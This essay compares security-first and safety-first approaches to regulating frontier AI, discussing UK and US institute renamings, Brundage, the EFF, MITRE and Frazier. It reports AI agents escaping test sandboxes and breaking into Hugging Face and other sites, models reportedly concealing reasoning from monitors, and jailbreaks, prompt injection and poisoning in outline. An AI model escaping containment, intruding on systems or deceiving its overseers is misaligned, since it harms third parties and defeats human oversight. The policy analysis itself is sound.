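# Security versus safety as priorities in AI regulation

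## What "security" and "safety" mean in AI regulation

Governments can regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. They can tell frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems, how to guard and run what they build, including who may access a system, where it may run during tests, what records to keep and how staff should respond when something goes wrong. They can also require companies to show that the system itself will not cause serious harm. People usually call the first approach security and the second safety, and since 2025 politicians, officials and AI companies have argued about which should come first. The argument is hard to follow because officials use "AI security" for at least four different kinds of work, one of which covers much of what other people mean by safety.

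Modern AI systems run on models, programs that nobody writes line by line. During training, computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output on a huge body of examples comes out the way the developer wants. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and train it further to change how it behaves. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers can't look up a model's behaviour in its code, so they learn what it does largely through evaluations, which are tests, usually run before release, of what it can do or tends to do. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through a task over many steps with little supervision. Its mistakes can therefore go beyond bad text to actions such as deleting a database.

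A regulator might require such a company to restrict and log access to the model weights, and might separately require it to show that the model will not help build a weapon.

The first concerns an operational control, a measure that an organisation runs around a model. An inspector can ask for the list of staff with access, try to log in with an account that should fail, and compare the access log with the list. The result doesn't depend on what the model can do, so the same test applies whether the model is harmless or dangerous.

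The second rule concerns a model property, something true of the trained model itself. The property may be a capability (whether the model has the knowledge) or a tendency (whether it refuses to share it). A claim about either one covers every request that anyone might type, but testers can try only some of them. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report that appeared in The Indian Express, described four experts at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, asking a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. The chatbot declined, but it eventually answered after the experts used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. An evaluation that used only the plain requests would have passed the model.

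Developers can meet the second rule partly with a control, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers before they reach the user. The filter doesn't change the underlying model, so anyone who steals the weights gets the model without the filter.

### The definition by intent, and where it fails

Security and safety are usually distinguished by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as an AI system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It defines security as the property of staying resilient against intentional attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations.

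They illustrate the difference with a message m that Alice sends Bob over a noisy line. She attaches a checksum, S = CRC(m), a short number computed from the message by a public formula. Bob applies the same formula to the message he receives, and if his result differs from the checksum, he knows that noise has caused damage. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can use the public formula to attach a new checksum that matches. To detect her changes, Alice needs a code that also depends on a secret key, S = MAC(m, k), which Eve cannot compute without k. The damage to Bob is the same in both cases, but the defences differ because Eve can adapt to them and noise cannot.

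Older engineering fields such as aviation and nuclear power also separate safety against accidents from security against malicious acts, as Lin and colleagues point out, following earlier work by Xiangyu Qi and others. At a nuclear plant, backup cooling is a safety measure, while guards and inventory checks on nuclear material are security measures. The two overlap when a saboteur attacks the cooling system, but the distinction mostly works, partly because nuclear fuel, unlike some AI systems, can't answer questions or take actions.

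Misuse of AI systems can be hard to classify as a security or a safety problem. Suppose a user asks a chatbot in plain words for help with a cyber-attack, and gets it. The user intends harm, which suggests a security problem. But nobody has attacked the chatbot, which is working as its developer left it, so the case does not fit a definition of security as resilience against attacks on the system. Lin and colleagues treat a user's reliance on wrong medical advice as a safety failure, and an attacker forcing a model past its filters as a security failure. But their table of chatbot risks lists harmful instructions under safety and deliberate use of a chatbot to write malicious code under security, and a single answer can be both. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counts malicious use as a safety matter. The British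 government counts it as a security matter, as its renaming of the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute shows.

Jailbreaks pose a different problem. A jailbreak is a prompt that defeats a model's refusals, like the ones the British testers' algorithm eventually found. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as though its user had given them. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) also counts a user's own attempt to override a system's instructions as prompt injection, and calls it direct. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are deliberate attacks, so by intent they belong to security. But the weakness they exploit is in the trained model itself, and guarding the weights does not fix it. *Untangling safety from AI security is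 tough, experts say* (Axios, February 2025) found that experts agreed AI security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacks and data breaches. They disagreed about safety, which some stretched to include jailbreaks.

The hardest case is an AI agent that breaks into a computer system without being told to attack it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) notes that frontier models did this to several organisations during tests in 2026. The event is an ordinary intrusion for the victim, but it is also unintended behaviour by the developer's product, which is a central safety concern. A definition based on intent can't classify it unless we attribute an intention to the software, and the adversaries Lin and colleagues list are hackers, criminal organisations, states and insiders, not AI systems. *For Policy's Sake*, a LessWrong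 post by a lawyer who works in AI governance, has a similar problem. It describes AI security as protecting AI from malicious human actors, but includes stopping agents from copying themselves out of a company's systems, which need not involve a malicious human.

Intent sorts the causes of harm. Regulators write rules about things that somebody can inspect or test, and those sort differently:

| | Rule about an operational control | Rule about a model property |
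|---|---|---|
| **A person means harm** | Restrict and log access to the weights | Show that the model resists jailbreaks |
| **Nobody means harm** | Run agents under test in an isolated environment | Show that the model stays within its instructions |

It helps to use "AI security" for protection against deliberate theft, tampering, manipulation or intrusion, and "AI safety" for the absence of harm from an AI system's own behavior, including accidents and unintended goals. Whether a rule concerns a control or a property is a separate question, which its drafters should answer explicitly. The dispute over priorities is mostly about that question, although it uses the words "security" and "safety".

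### Four jobs under one name

In its narrowest use, AI security means protecting a developer's weights and secrets. The weights matter most because the developer cannot recall a stolen copy, which the thief can run on other machines and retrain to drop its refusals. NIST (2026), the American standards institute that houses the government's AI testing centre, listed protecting US AI from adversaries among the centre's focus areas in March 2026. For an open-weight model, this job largely disappears once the developer publishes the weights, whether or not the model is dangerous.

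Containment means keeping a running AI system inside the environment and permissions that its developer gave it. The possible intruder is the company's own agent, which is already inside and may hold working credentials, so a log of which employees opened the weights would not catch it. The tools are isolated test environments, tight limits on network access, monitoring, and a plan for shutting things down. NIST also has guidance on this, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. In Britain, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in October 2026 that ministers would amend a pending cyber security bill to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A harm that most researchers would call a safety failure may therefore enter British law through a security statute.

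Businesses that buy AI products tend to use "security" to mean protecting those products against manipulation. Chang and colleagues, who work at the network equipment company Cisco, catalogue 19 attacker goals, 40 techniques and 112 variations on them, from prompt injection to tampering with the software components on which a product depends. Cisco sells defences against such attacks and so has an interest in a long list, though the attacks it names are well known elsewhere. Its definition of AI security also includes accountability, meaning that people must be able to trace and control what an agent does with the permissions they give it. This requirement is close to containment, but with the customer rather than the developer in control.

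In its broadest use, "security" means protecting a country from attacks that AI makes easier. The targets to protect are hospitals, power grids and the public, and an attacker may use an AI system that nobody has tampered with. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an Agence France-Presse article of October 2026, reports that the British government planned to spend a further £120 million on the AI Security Institute for this purpose, and £100 million on a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats.

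The institute contributes to that work mostly by evaluating models. Its staff test whether a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a network, and both are properties of the model. A minister who wants "security first" in this sense is therefore asking for the second rule, the one about weapons, while a company that uses the same phrase may mean only the first.

### How the words became policy

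Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (14 February 2025), ministers said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They added a team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

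Critics doubted the reassurance. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) took the UK institute's new partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to using AI for defence and national security. Siddharth Yadav, in a commentary for ORF Middle East, placed Britain in a "pro-security" camp and wrote that its new institute would focus on external threats and not on faults within AI systems.

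Yadav's reading does not fit what Kyle said at the time. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's scientists also wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and he called the loss of control over advanced systems catastrophic. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science committee, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that other programmes in his department would cover bias. On this evidence, the British change narrowed the subject matter by leaving out discrimination and speech, but kept unintended behaviour in. The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and does not mention security. It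 shares research with the Australian and Canadian AI Safety Institutes, which never changed their names, under agreements set out in DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* (2026) and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

The US government removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute in 2025 without replacing it with "security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick said officials had for too long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI would still test models, making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical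 weapons". It would also examine foreign systems for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a system behaves, and represent American interests against burdensome regulation abroad.

The risks the department gave as examples all involve people misusing a model. Its statement includes nothing like Kyle's remarks about human control, although the words "such as" allow for other risks. Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a real change of priorities, away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The instruction to resist foreign regulation supports this view, since it has little to do with testing models. The evaluations are evidence against it, but how strong that evidence is depends largely on how many of them the centre carries out and publishes.

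The American centre was renamed a second time in 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in government, the same role the department gave CAISI in 2025, with "SI" replacing "AI" in the text. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, as the Associated Press explained in a report published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The headlines there and on the PBS News version, *AP sources* (2026), still call the body a center for AI safety.

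## The case for regulating security first

People who want governments to regulate security first make five claims. Weak security at AI companies has already done harm. Engineers already know most of the remedies. Once somebody steals or alters a model, the developer's promises about its safety no longer hold. Rules about isolation and monitoring will still make sense after today's models are obsolete. Such rules also interfere less with speech and research than rules about what a model may know or say.

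Few advocates make all five claims, and they don't all want to protect the same thing. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wrote *Why Security Comes First* as Donald Trump's second administration was preparing to take office. He called preventing theft of, and tampering with, AI technology "the highest AI policy priority", but in the body of the essay he describes security as one of his top few priorities and safety as "also very important". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, cares more about the damage that AI companies' agents do to other people's computers. Krti Tallam (2025), in *Security-First AI*, treats security as a layer beneath safety, transparency and accountability, all of which fail if security fails.

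The forerunner is MITRE's *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (2023). MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government, sorted AI by how people use it. Where AI is a component of a larger system, MITRE wanted existing regulators to extend their current rules, with the Food and Drug Administration, for example, covering AI in medical software. It also wanted developers to write an assurance case, a documented argument with evidence that the system behaves as they claim, before deployment. Where AI helps a person do something, MITRE wanted records good enough to trace misuse to that person, and penalties that rise with the harm. Where AI acts on its own, it wanted the government to harden critical infrastructure and fund research on alignment, getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Much of this goes beyond security as the word is now used. An assurance case,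 for example, is partly a claim about how a system behaves, which is what safety advocates ask for.

### Harm that has already happened

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI researchers. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, urged legislators to aim any new law at the "immediate, demonstrated risks" from incidents like this one, while "doomsday AI scenarios" filled the news. Two months later McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, listed numerous third-party websites among the victims, including that of the Australian healthcare system. They added that developers detected most of the breaches only long afterwards, because they were not monitoring their own tests properly. Anthropic, for example, found three breaches by its Claude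 models only when it reviewed its old evaluations after OpenAI's disclosure, according to MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident*.

These are all failures of containment, and none shows that anyone has stolen a frontier model, which is what Brundage fears most. For theft, he relies on expert opinion, based on interviews with staff at frontier companies, that those companies were years away from being able to stop well-resourced attackers such as China and Russia, even if they tried hard. He adds that a company with lax security might never discover a theft, and that the public might not hear of it if the company did. That is plausible, but it means that a lack of reported thefts is consistent with many thefts or none. Nearly two years later, Rob Wiblin wrote in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* only that it was "entirely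 possible" that the Chinese government was stealing American companies' weights.

The EFF wants new laws to answer risks that incidents have already demonstrated. A legislator who applied that standard would start with rules on test environments and monitoring, and leave model weights until later. Brundage would probably start with the weights. He wanted the work to begin as soon as possible because he expected adequate defences to take years, while AI systems would soon be much more capable. That is a reasonable argument, but it rests on forecasts rather than past incidents.

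### Remedies that engineers already know

The EFF says that stronger sandboxing (running a program where it can't reach other systems) and better monitoring, both longstanding practices, would have prevented or limited the Hugging Face breach. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, lists similar measures in its *Issue Brief*, including security reviews before a system goes live and after any significant change, simulated attacks, and bounties for outsiders who report weaknesses. Almost none of these measures are specific to AI, so a regulator could borrow the whole list from other industries without settling questions about the nature or goals of AI models.

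One way to turn such a list into law is a safe harbour. Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation* (2026) reported that Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, described the idea at a Harvard panel in 2026. The law would name some basic steps, such as using the current secure version of an open-source package, and a company would be liable when something went wrong only if it had skipped them. Knake would not make companies answer for every error in their software, because he thinks that would kill off software development. A safe harbour appeals to governments because a court only has to check whether the company took the steps.

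James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist on the same panel, doubted it would be so easy. For decades companies such as Microsoft and Amazon have protected their data centres without formal regulation. With AI, he said, someone outside the building can trick the software inside into misbehaving by typing commands to it. Knake's example works because an open-source package has a version known to be secure. No language model is known to resist prompt injection, so a safe harbour would either exclude that weakness or protect companies that had not fixed it.

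The claim that "the remedies are known" fits carelessness in a test environment much better than theft by Chinese or Russian intelligence. If Brundage's experts are right that defending against such theft would take years even with effort, the remedies can't simply be applied now. He discusses new chip features, new data centre designs and security clearances for staff.

The EFF has also become more confident than the evidence allows. In September Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues wrote that good practice could have "mitigated or prevented" the Hugging Face incident. In November McKinney and Python wrote that the incidents "likely would not have occurred". The September statement relies on reports by OpenAI and METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes the investigations of these incidents as voluntary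 and limited in scope, with important questions left open. OpenAI writes in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models got around controls meant to isolate them. That is consistent with the EFF's view that the controls were poor, but also with the less comfortable view that reasonable controls failed.

Independent investigation would help to settle this, and support for it extends beyond the security-first camp. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a bill from Senator Ed Markey that would create a five-member board with subpoena power. The board would investigate major cyber incidents, publish its findings and run an anonymous scheme for reporting near misses, but it would not regulate anybody. MeriTalk reported that a coalition including the Future of Life Institute, a group best known for its warnings about catastrophic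 AI, had asked the White House for an independent investigation in July. Existing rules leave a gap for lawmakers to fill. GovAI notes that California officials judged that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, and that the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation.

Liability may be another gap. Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues want new legislation to stop AI companies from taking unreasonable risks with the public's security where existing law does not. Lawmakers and lawyers disagree about how far existing law falls short. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes three options they are debating: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main American anti-hacking statute), rules from the Federal Trade Commission, and a new federal law.

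### Does safety need security, and does that settle the order?

The most philosophical argument for regulating security first is that safety depends on security. As Brundage puts it, "You can't govern a technology if it won't sit in one place". A developer might promise that its model refuses to help with weapons, that staff watch for abuse, and that the company will withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The company can keep these promises only while it is the one running the model, and a thief with a copy has no reason to keep them. Tampering does its damage earlier, because someone who slips poisoned examples into the training data can give the model a hidden behaviour that the developer may never trigger before certifying the model.

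Tallam extends the claim from stolen weights to AI security in general, with less success. Tallam's example is a system aligned with human values that an attacker can still manipulate with crafted inputs if the underlying infrastructure lacks robust security. But crafted inputs, like jailbreaks, exploit the trained model itself, and they work just as well on a perfectly secured server. Tallam also counts adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks to help it withstand them, as a security measure. If improving the model counts as security, then security must come before safety, but only because the definition includes much of safety.

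Brundage's version is sound as far as it goes. The trouble is the step from "safety needs security" to "regulate security first". A toy calculation shows why the second doesn't follow from the first. Let s be the probability that a model stays in its developer's hands, unaltered. Let m be the probability that it does no serious harm there, and q the lower probability that it does no serious harm after somebody steals or alters it. Then:

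P(no serious harm) = s·m + (1 − s)·q

Safety work raises m, which helps only if the model stays with its developer, so each unit of m adds s to the total. Each unit of s adds m − q, the benefit of keeping the model with its developer. With the invented values m = 0.9 and q = 0.5, raising s by 0.1 adds 0.04. If s is 0.8, raising m by 0.1 adds 0.08, so safety work helps more. If s is only 0.2, raising m by 0.1 adds just 0.02, so security work helps more.

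Safety depends on security in both cases, yet the priority flips. What decides it is how likely theft is and how much worse a stolen copy would be, as well as what each improvement costs. The calculation also has an awkward implication for anyone who wants to do security and leave safety for later. If a model is dangerous in its developer's own hands, so that m is close to q, locking it up against thieves gains almost nothing. (Containment doesn't fit this picture, because its purpose is to limit what a model does while the developer still has it.)

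Security regulation also depends on safety testing. Protecting weights against a foreign intelligence service is expensive and would be a waste for a model that can't do much harm, so someone first has to find out which models are dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' written policies. The first common element it lists is a set of capability thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks and call for new safeguards. The second is security for the weights. A regulator who followed that design would need to test models to know how much security to require.

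Brundage also argues from lead times, and this argument is better than the one from dependence. He expects AI to speed up safety research, which is mostly a matter of bits, because a reasonably safe model can help design its successor's training. But much of security, in his phrase, involves atoms, and a model can't do physical construction. Secure chips and data centres take longer to build than the time between one generation of models and the next, so work on them has to start early.

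I think this argument supports starting the building work early, but a government can do that by funding the work, changing procurement rules or sorting out clearances. None of those is a reason to delay rules on model safety.

The argument also assumes that the current model is safe enough to trust with work on the next one. Brundage acknowledges this condition with "if safe-ish", but safety rules are supposed to determine whether a model meets it. Part of security is also software work, and AI may speed that up too, since OpenAI now wants to use its models to find and fix software vulnerabilities.

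Brundage's remaining argument is about incentives. A company pays for its own security, while most of the harm from a theft falls on the country or the world. A company that spends heavily on security by itself may also fall behind competitors that don't. These points are true, but they apply to safety too, since the victims of an unsafe model are mostly outsiders. Companies at least have their own reasons to guard their weights, which are a valuable asset. Brundage admits that he can't do the comparison justice, and says only that security has the weaker incentives "at least at the standard we should be aiming for". His argument depends on that qualification, because companies have good commercial reasons to keep out ordinary thieves but much weaker ones to keep out the Russian state.

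Brundage himself says that in reality "we should just be multi-tasking". Wiblin suggests the most literal version of security first, in which Congress could require companies to stop foreign theft of their weights before they continue training more powerful models. If Brundage's experts are right about how long that would take, the rule would amount to a pause, and many people who like security rules for being modest would not vote for it.

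### Rules that outlast the model

Rules written around a technical feature of AI tend to become outdated. In 2023, MITRE argued on this basis against regulating access to computing power, because new techniques were already reducing the need for it. Its example was weak, because the technique it cited reduces the computing power needed to adapt an existing model, not to train a new one. By contrast, MITRE expected attacks to look much the same whoever carried them out. A person, a person with AI help and a malicious AI agent would all have to get into a power station's systems through the same openings, so a rule requiring the operator to close those openings doesn't depend on the kind of attacker.

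The same reasoning applies inside a laboratory. A requirement to run tests in isolation and keep logs doesn't depend on how the model works, so it would still apply if companies completely changed how they build AI. MITRE anticipated a similar requirement. It opposed limits on research towards more general AI, but thought that research on systems that act on their own would need safe environments with regulated guidelines, similar to the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes.

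Biosafety levels are a good comparison because they also show the limit of the claim. A laboratory needs to know how dangerous a microbe is before it can choose the level. Similarly, a rule to "isolate the system under test" can stay in law for decades, but the isolation that was adequate for a chatbot in 2023 is not adequate for an agent that can find unknown flaws in its containment. Tallam likewise describes security in general as a continuous process of assessment, because attackers keep changing their methods. *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, written by two practitioners for Tech Policy Press, credits the success of cybersecurity to designing for uncertainty and turning best practice into rules that can adapt. The aim of a security rule can therefore last, but somebody will have to keep revising the standard used to meet it as models improve.

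### Speech and research

Unlike a ban on certain model outputs, a requirement that a company log access to its model's weights doesn't restrict what people can ask or read. This difference helps explain why the EFF, a civil liberties group that is usually wary of regulating technology, is willing to support security rules. Researchers also benefit, because a requirement to isolate dangerous tests still lets them run the tests.

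How much security rules intrude on people depends on which rules a government picks. MITRE wanted AI systems to keep records that document the intent of people who use them to cause harm. Those records would probably have to include what people typed, and since a company can't know in advance which users will cause harm, it would probably have to keep them for everyone. MITRE also suggested letting outside watchdogs monitor trends in real time, and potentially content, "within privacy bounds", which is much more intrusive than a sandbox.

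A law requiring the weights of every model above a chosen capability level to stay secret would ban open-weight models above that level and prevent a lot of independent research. Brundage acknowledges this, and thinks it is sometimes good to give everyone access to a technology. He objects that companies currently can't keep a technology fully protected even if they want to.

National security brings secrecy as well. Matthew Guariglia (2026), testifying for the EFF in June, said that the risks of generative AI grow when it becomes part of national security and cybersecurity infrastructure. He objected to its use for mass surveillance partly because secrecy stops the public and lawmakers from learning when the models make mistakes. The EFF's version of security first would make companies answer to the public for the damage they do, but a version run by intelligence agencies could easily remove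 that public accountability.

### Frazier's capability leaps

In *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, published in The Regulatory Review, Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, proposed a different use of the word "security". Security had become the dominant theme in American AI policy after Vice President JD Vance's speech at the 2025 Paris AI summit, and Frazier argued that it should cover capability leaps, meaning abilities that let malicious people do what was previously impossible, or possible only for a few well-resourced actors. His most urgent example is designing a pathogen without scientific training. He considers deepfakes, bias and misinformation familiar problems that existing law can handle with modest changes.

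He would require supervised access to systems that can help design biological material, attack testing of systems that act autonomously, and hardware-level limits on computing for systems that show capabilities in sensitive fields. He would also have Congress pay for biodefence and for hardening critical infrastructure, including backup control systems with no connection to outside networks.

Supervised access is an operational control, and backup systems protect the public whatever any AI company does. But Frazier's rules cover a system only if its model can do the dangerous thing, so nobody can apply them without first testing for that ability, and his compulsory testing is in effect a model evaluation. His proposal is about security in the sense that it protects a country from attack. In the debate over priorities, it belongs with proposals for regulators to judge models, though it focuses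 on what a model can do and much less on what it tends to do.

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have since introduced a similar bill, the American AI Security Act, in November 2026. Though titled a security bill, it would require a fairly strict review of models before deployment. Developers of covered models would have to give the National Security Agency access before release, along with information about training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber-attacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, unless the government missed its deadline.

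Frazier's proposal also differs from MITRE's, although both carry the same label. MITRE preferred existing regulators because AI would soon be part of most technology and because those regulators already knew their industries. Frazier would also leave familiar harms to existing law, but he wants special rules for threats that he thinks AI has made new. He concedes that reasonable people might disagree about where a leap begins, and uses privacy as a borderline case. That boundary would decide who gets regulated. He says that exempting "boring AI", his term for scheduling software and business analytics, would spare smaller firms that can't afford compliance departments.

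Frazier starts from the claim that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had shown that reaching the frontier was cheaper than people had assumed. That claim is also a problem for Brundage, because the more companies can build or download a dangerous model, the less a government gains by guarding the weights of a few American laboratories.

### Guarding the laboratory or the product

Some of the sharpest critics of this agenda are security specialists. They complain that "AI security" increasingly means stopping China from stealing models from OpenAI or Anthropic, while hospitals, banks and government offices install AI products that almost anyone can manipulate. Protecting models from theft does nothing to prevent that manipulation, which takes different skills to address. Engineers can usually patch a flaw in ordinary software, but if an attacker can talk a model into revealing private data, the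 company may have to retrain the model, change its instructions or accept some risk. The critics also worry about what happens once governments treat a technology as a strategic asset. In the 1990s, American officials cited national security when they pressed for a way into encrypted communications, even though criminals could have used it too.

The theft of a frontier model is arguably a more urgent problem than the manipulation of an AI product, because nobody can disconnect a stolen model. A manipulated customer service bot can leak records, which is serious, but its owner can disconnect it. Owners can also reduce the damage a product can do by cutting its permissions. And protecting laboratories doesn't stop anyone from protecting products. OpenAI's proposals, for instance, would have governments place security duties on developers, on the services that run models, on businesses that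 deploy them and on users.

The reply shows that a government could do both, but not that governments will, and the critics have some evidence on their side. When the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, urged the White House to adopt a national security strategy for frontier AI, its recommendations included stronger protection for weights and closer monitoring of foreign AI development, according to Digital Watch's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns of frontier AI cybersecurity risks*. Wiblin's suggested condition on further training also concerns weights. Rules on protecting weights would apply to a handful of companies and are easier to write than a rule on prompt injection, which nobody yet knows how to prevent reliably. A statute covering only the laboratories could pass in the name of AI security while leaving most organisations that use AI as easy to attack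 as before.

### Who gains

Companies that sell security have an obvious interest in this priority, since it would create demand for their products. Matt Keating of Booz Allen Hamilton and Malcolm Harkins of HiddenLayer, both security executives, complained in CyberScoop's *Putting an end to the AI cyber responsibility turf wars* that regulators had been stuck in conversations about ethics and social responsibility while serious vulnerabilities went unaddressed. They recommended risk assessments, attack testing and, perhaps eventually, a compulsory list of every AI component in a product. Tallam's paper lists affiliations with Berkeley and a company called Sentinel.AI, and Knake is a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in cybersecurity. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, and prompt injection would be a problem even if no one sold a defence against it.

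Large AI developers also gain from security rules, though less obviously. They have the most money to spend on passing security audits, whereas a rule about the model itself could block a release after they have spent heavily on training it. Strict weight security would also favour developers that keep their weights private over competitors whose business is publishing theirs. Frazier argues that the costs of broad regulation favour large incumbents, but expensive security standards could have the same effect. Kate Klonick (2026) suspects a different kind of self-interest. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, she argues that the real lesson of the Hugging Face breach is how self-serving hype about AI going rogue steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

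Commercial interest explains only part of the support for putting security first. If strong security were plainly good business for the laboratories, Brundage would have had no reason to write his essay. The EFF has no security product to sell, so its support is probably the best evidence that the case isn't just a sales pitch. But putting security first still leaves some people out. In a 2026 paper, the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, warned of regulatory capture and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established firms from new competitors. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), the group also wrote in that paper that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. None of the security rules described here would help someone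 who was wrongly refused a loan by a well-guarded, fully logged system.

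## The case for regulating the safety of the model

Security rules govern who can access a model and where it can run. People who want regulators to judge the model itself think these rules leave out the main question, which is whether anyone should be using it.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said it had heard of AI systems that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and others that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Such harms can occur even if no one steals or hacks the system. The committee also complained that developers can pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, which often have less power and are worse placed to spot risks.

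### Danger from the developer's side

Access controls separate insiders from outsiders. Because the developer is always an insider, these controls do not stop a company from releasing a model too early or relying on it too much in its own research. In October 2026, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told a Commons committee that they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* adds that former staff described commercial pressures, contracts and financial disincentives that can stop people raising concerns.

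People who resign over safety aren't typical of a company's staff, so their evidence doesn't show how common the worry is. But some people who stayed seem to share it. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that employees at both companies fear their most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely. Axios's sources, whom Business Standard doesn't name, said that some of these models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving explanations that satisfied the people monitoring them. If so, a security inspector could read a complete, untampered log and still misunderstand what the model was doing.

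OpenAI's own conduct supports the argument. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reported that Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI vice-president, told the MPs the company had scrapped the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because "it didn't refuse enough" and because its alignment had not progressed enough. Both reasons concern the trained model, and better security would not have changed either. Duff Gordon offered the decision as evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously, and for that model it is. But MPs also heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. Another company might have released the same model, or OpenAI might have done so under more financial pressure.

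Other dangers don't depend on what a developer intends its product to do. Regulators of medical devices and many other products start from the manufacturer's intended use. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and the same ability can serve opposite ends. At the same hearing, Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said that the company's Mythos model was finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month. This ability helps defenders who can fix the flaws in time, but also attackers who find one first. He accepted that such models might help people create biological or chemical weapons. A rule about approved uses would not stop a person who ignores it, so people who fear these capabilities want someone to check a model for them before it goes on sale.

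### Controls do not travel with published weights

The case for regulating the safety of the model is strongest for open-weight models. A developer that publishes the weights can no longer enforce its filters, monitor use or withdraw the model. A theft of the weights would have the same effect, but publication gives everyone a copy. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from this loss of control.

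Some of a model's safety can also be lost once the model leaves its developer's control. Users can retrain an open-weight model to drop its refusals, so a test showing that it refuses to help with a weapon is weak evidence of what it will do a month after release. Testers need to try to remove the refusals first and then test what dangerous help the model can give. In the toy formula for theft, s·m + (1 − s)·q, publishing the weights sets s to zero, which leaves only q, the chance that a copy outside the developer's control does no serious harm. Training a model to refuse raises m and may hardly affect q. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more likely to raise q, though a determined person could try to retrain the model on that material.

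Publication also changes what a mistake costs. Suppose that testers wrongly pass a dangerous model with probability p, and that the model then does harm h in each month that people can use it. If the developer runs the model and takes t months to notice the problem and withdraw it, the expected harm is p·h·t. If the developer has published the weights, the harm continues for the L months that copies stay in use:

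- model that the developer runs: p·h·t
- published model: p·h·L

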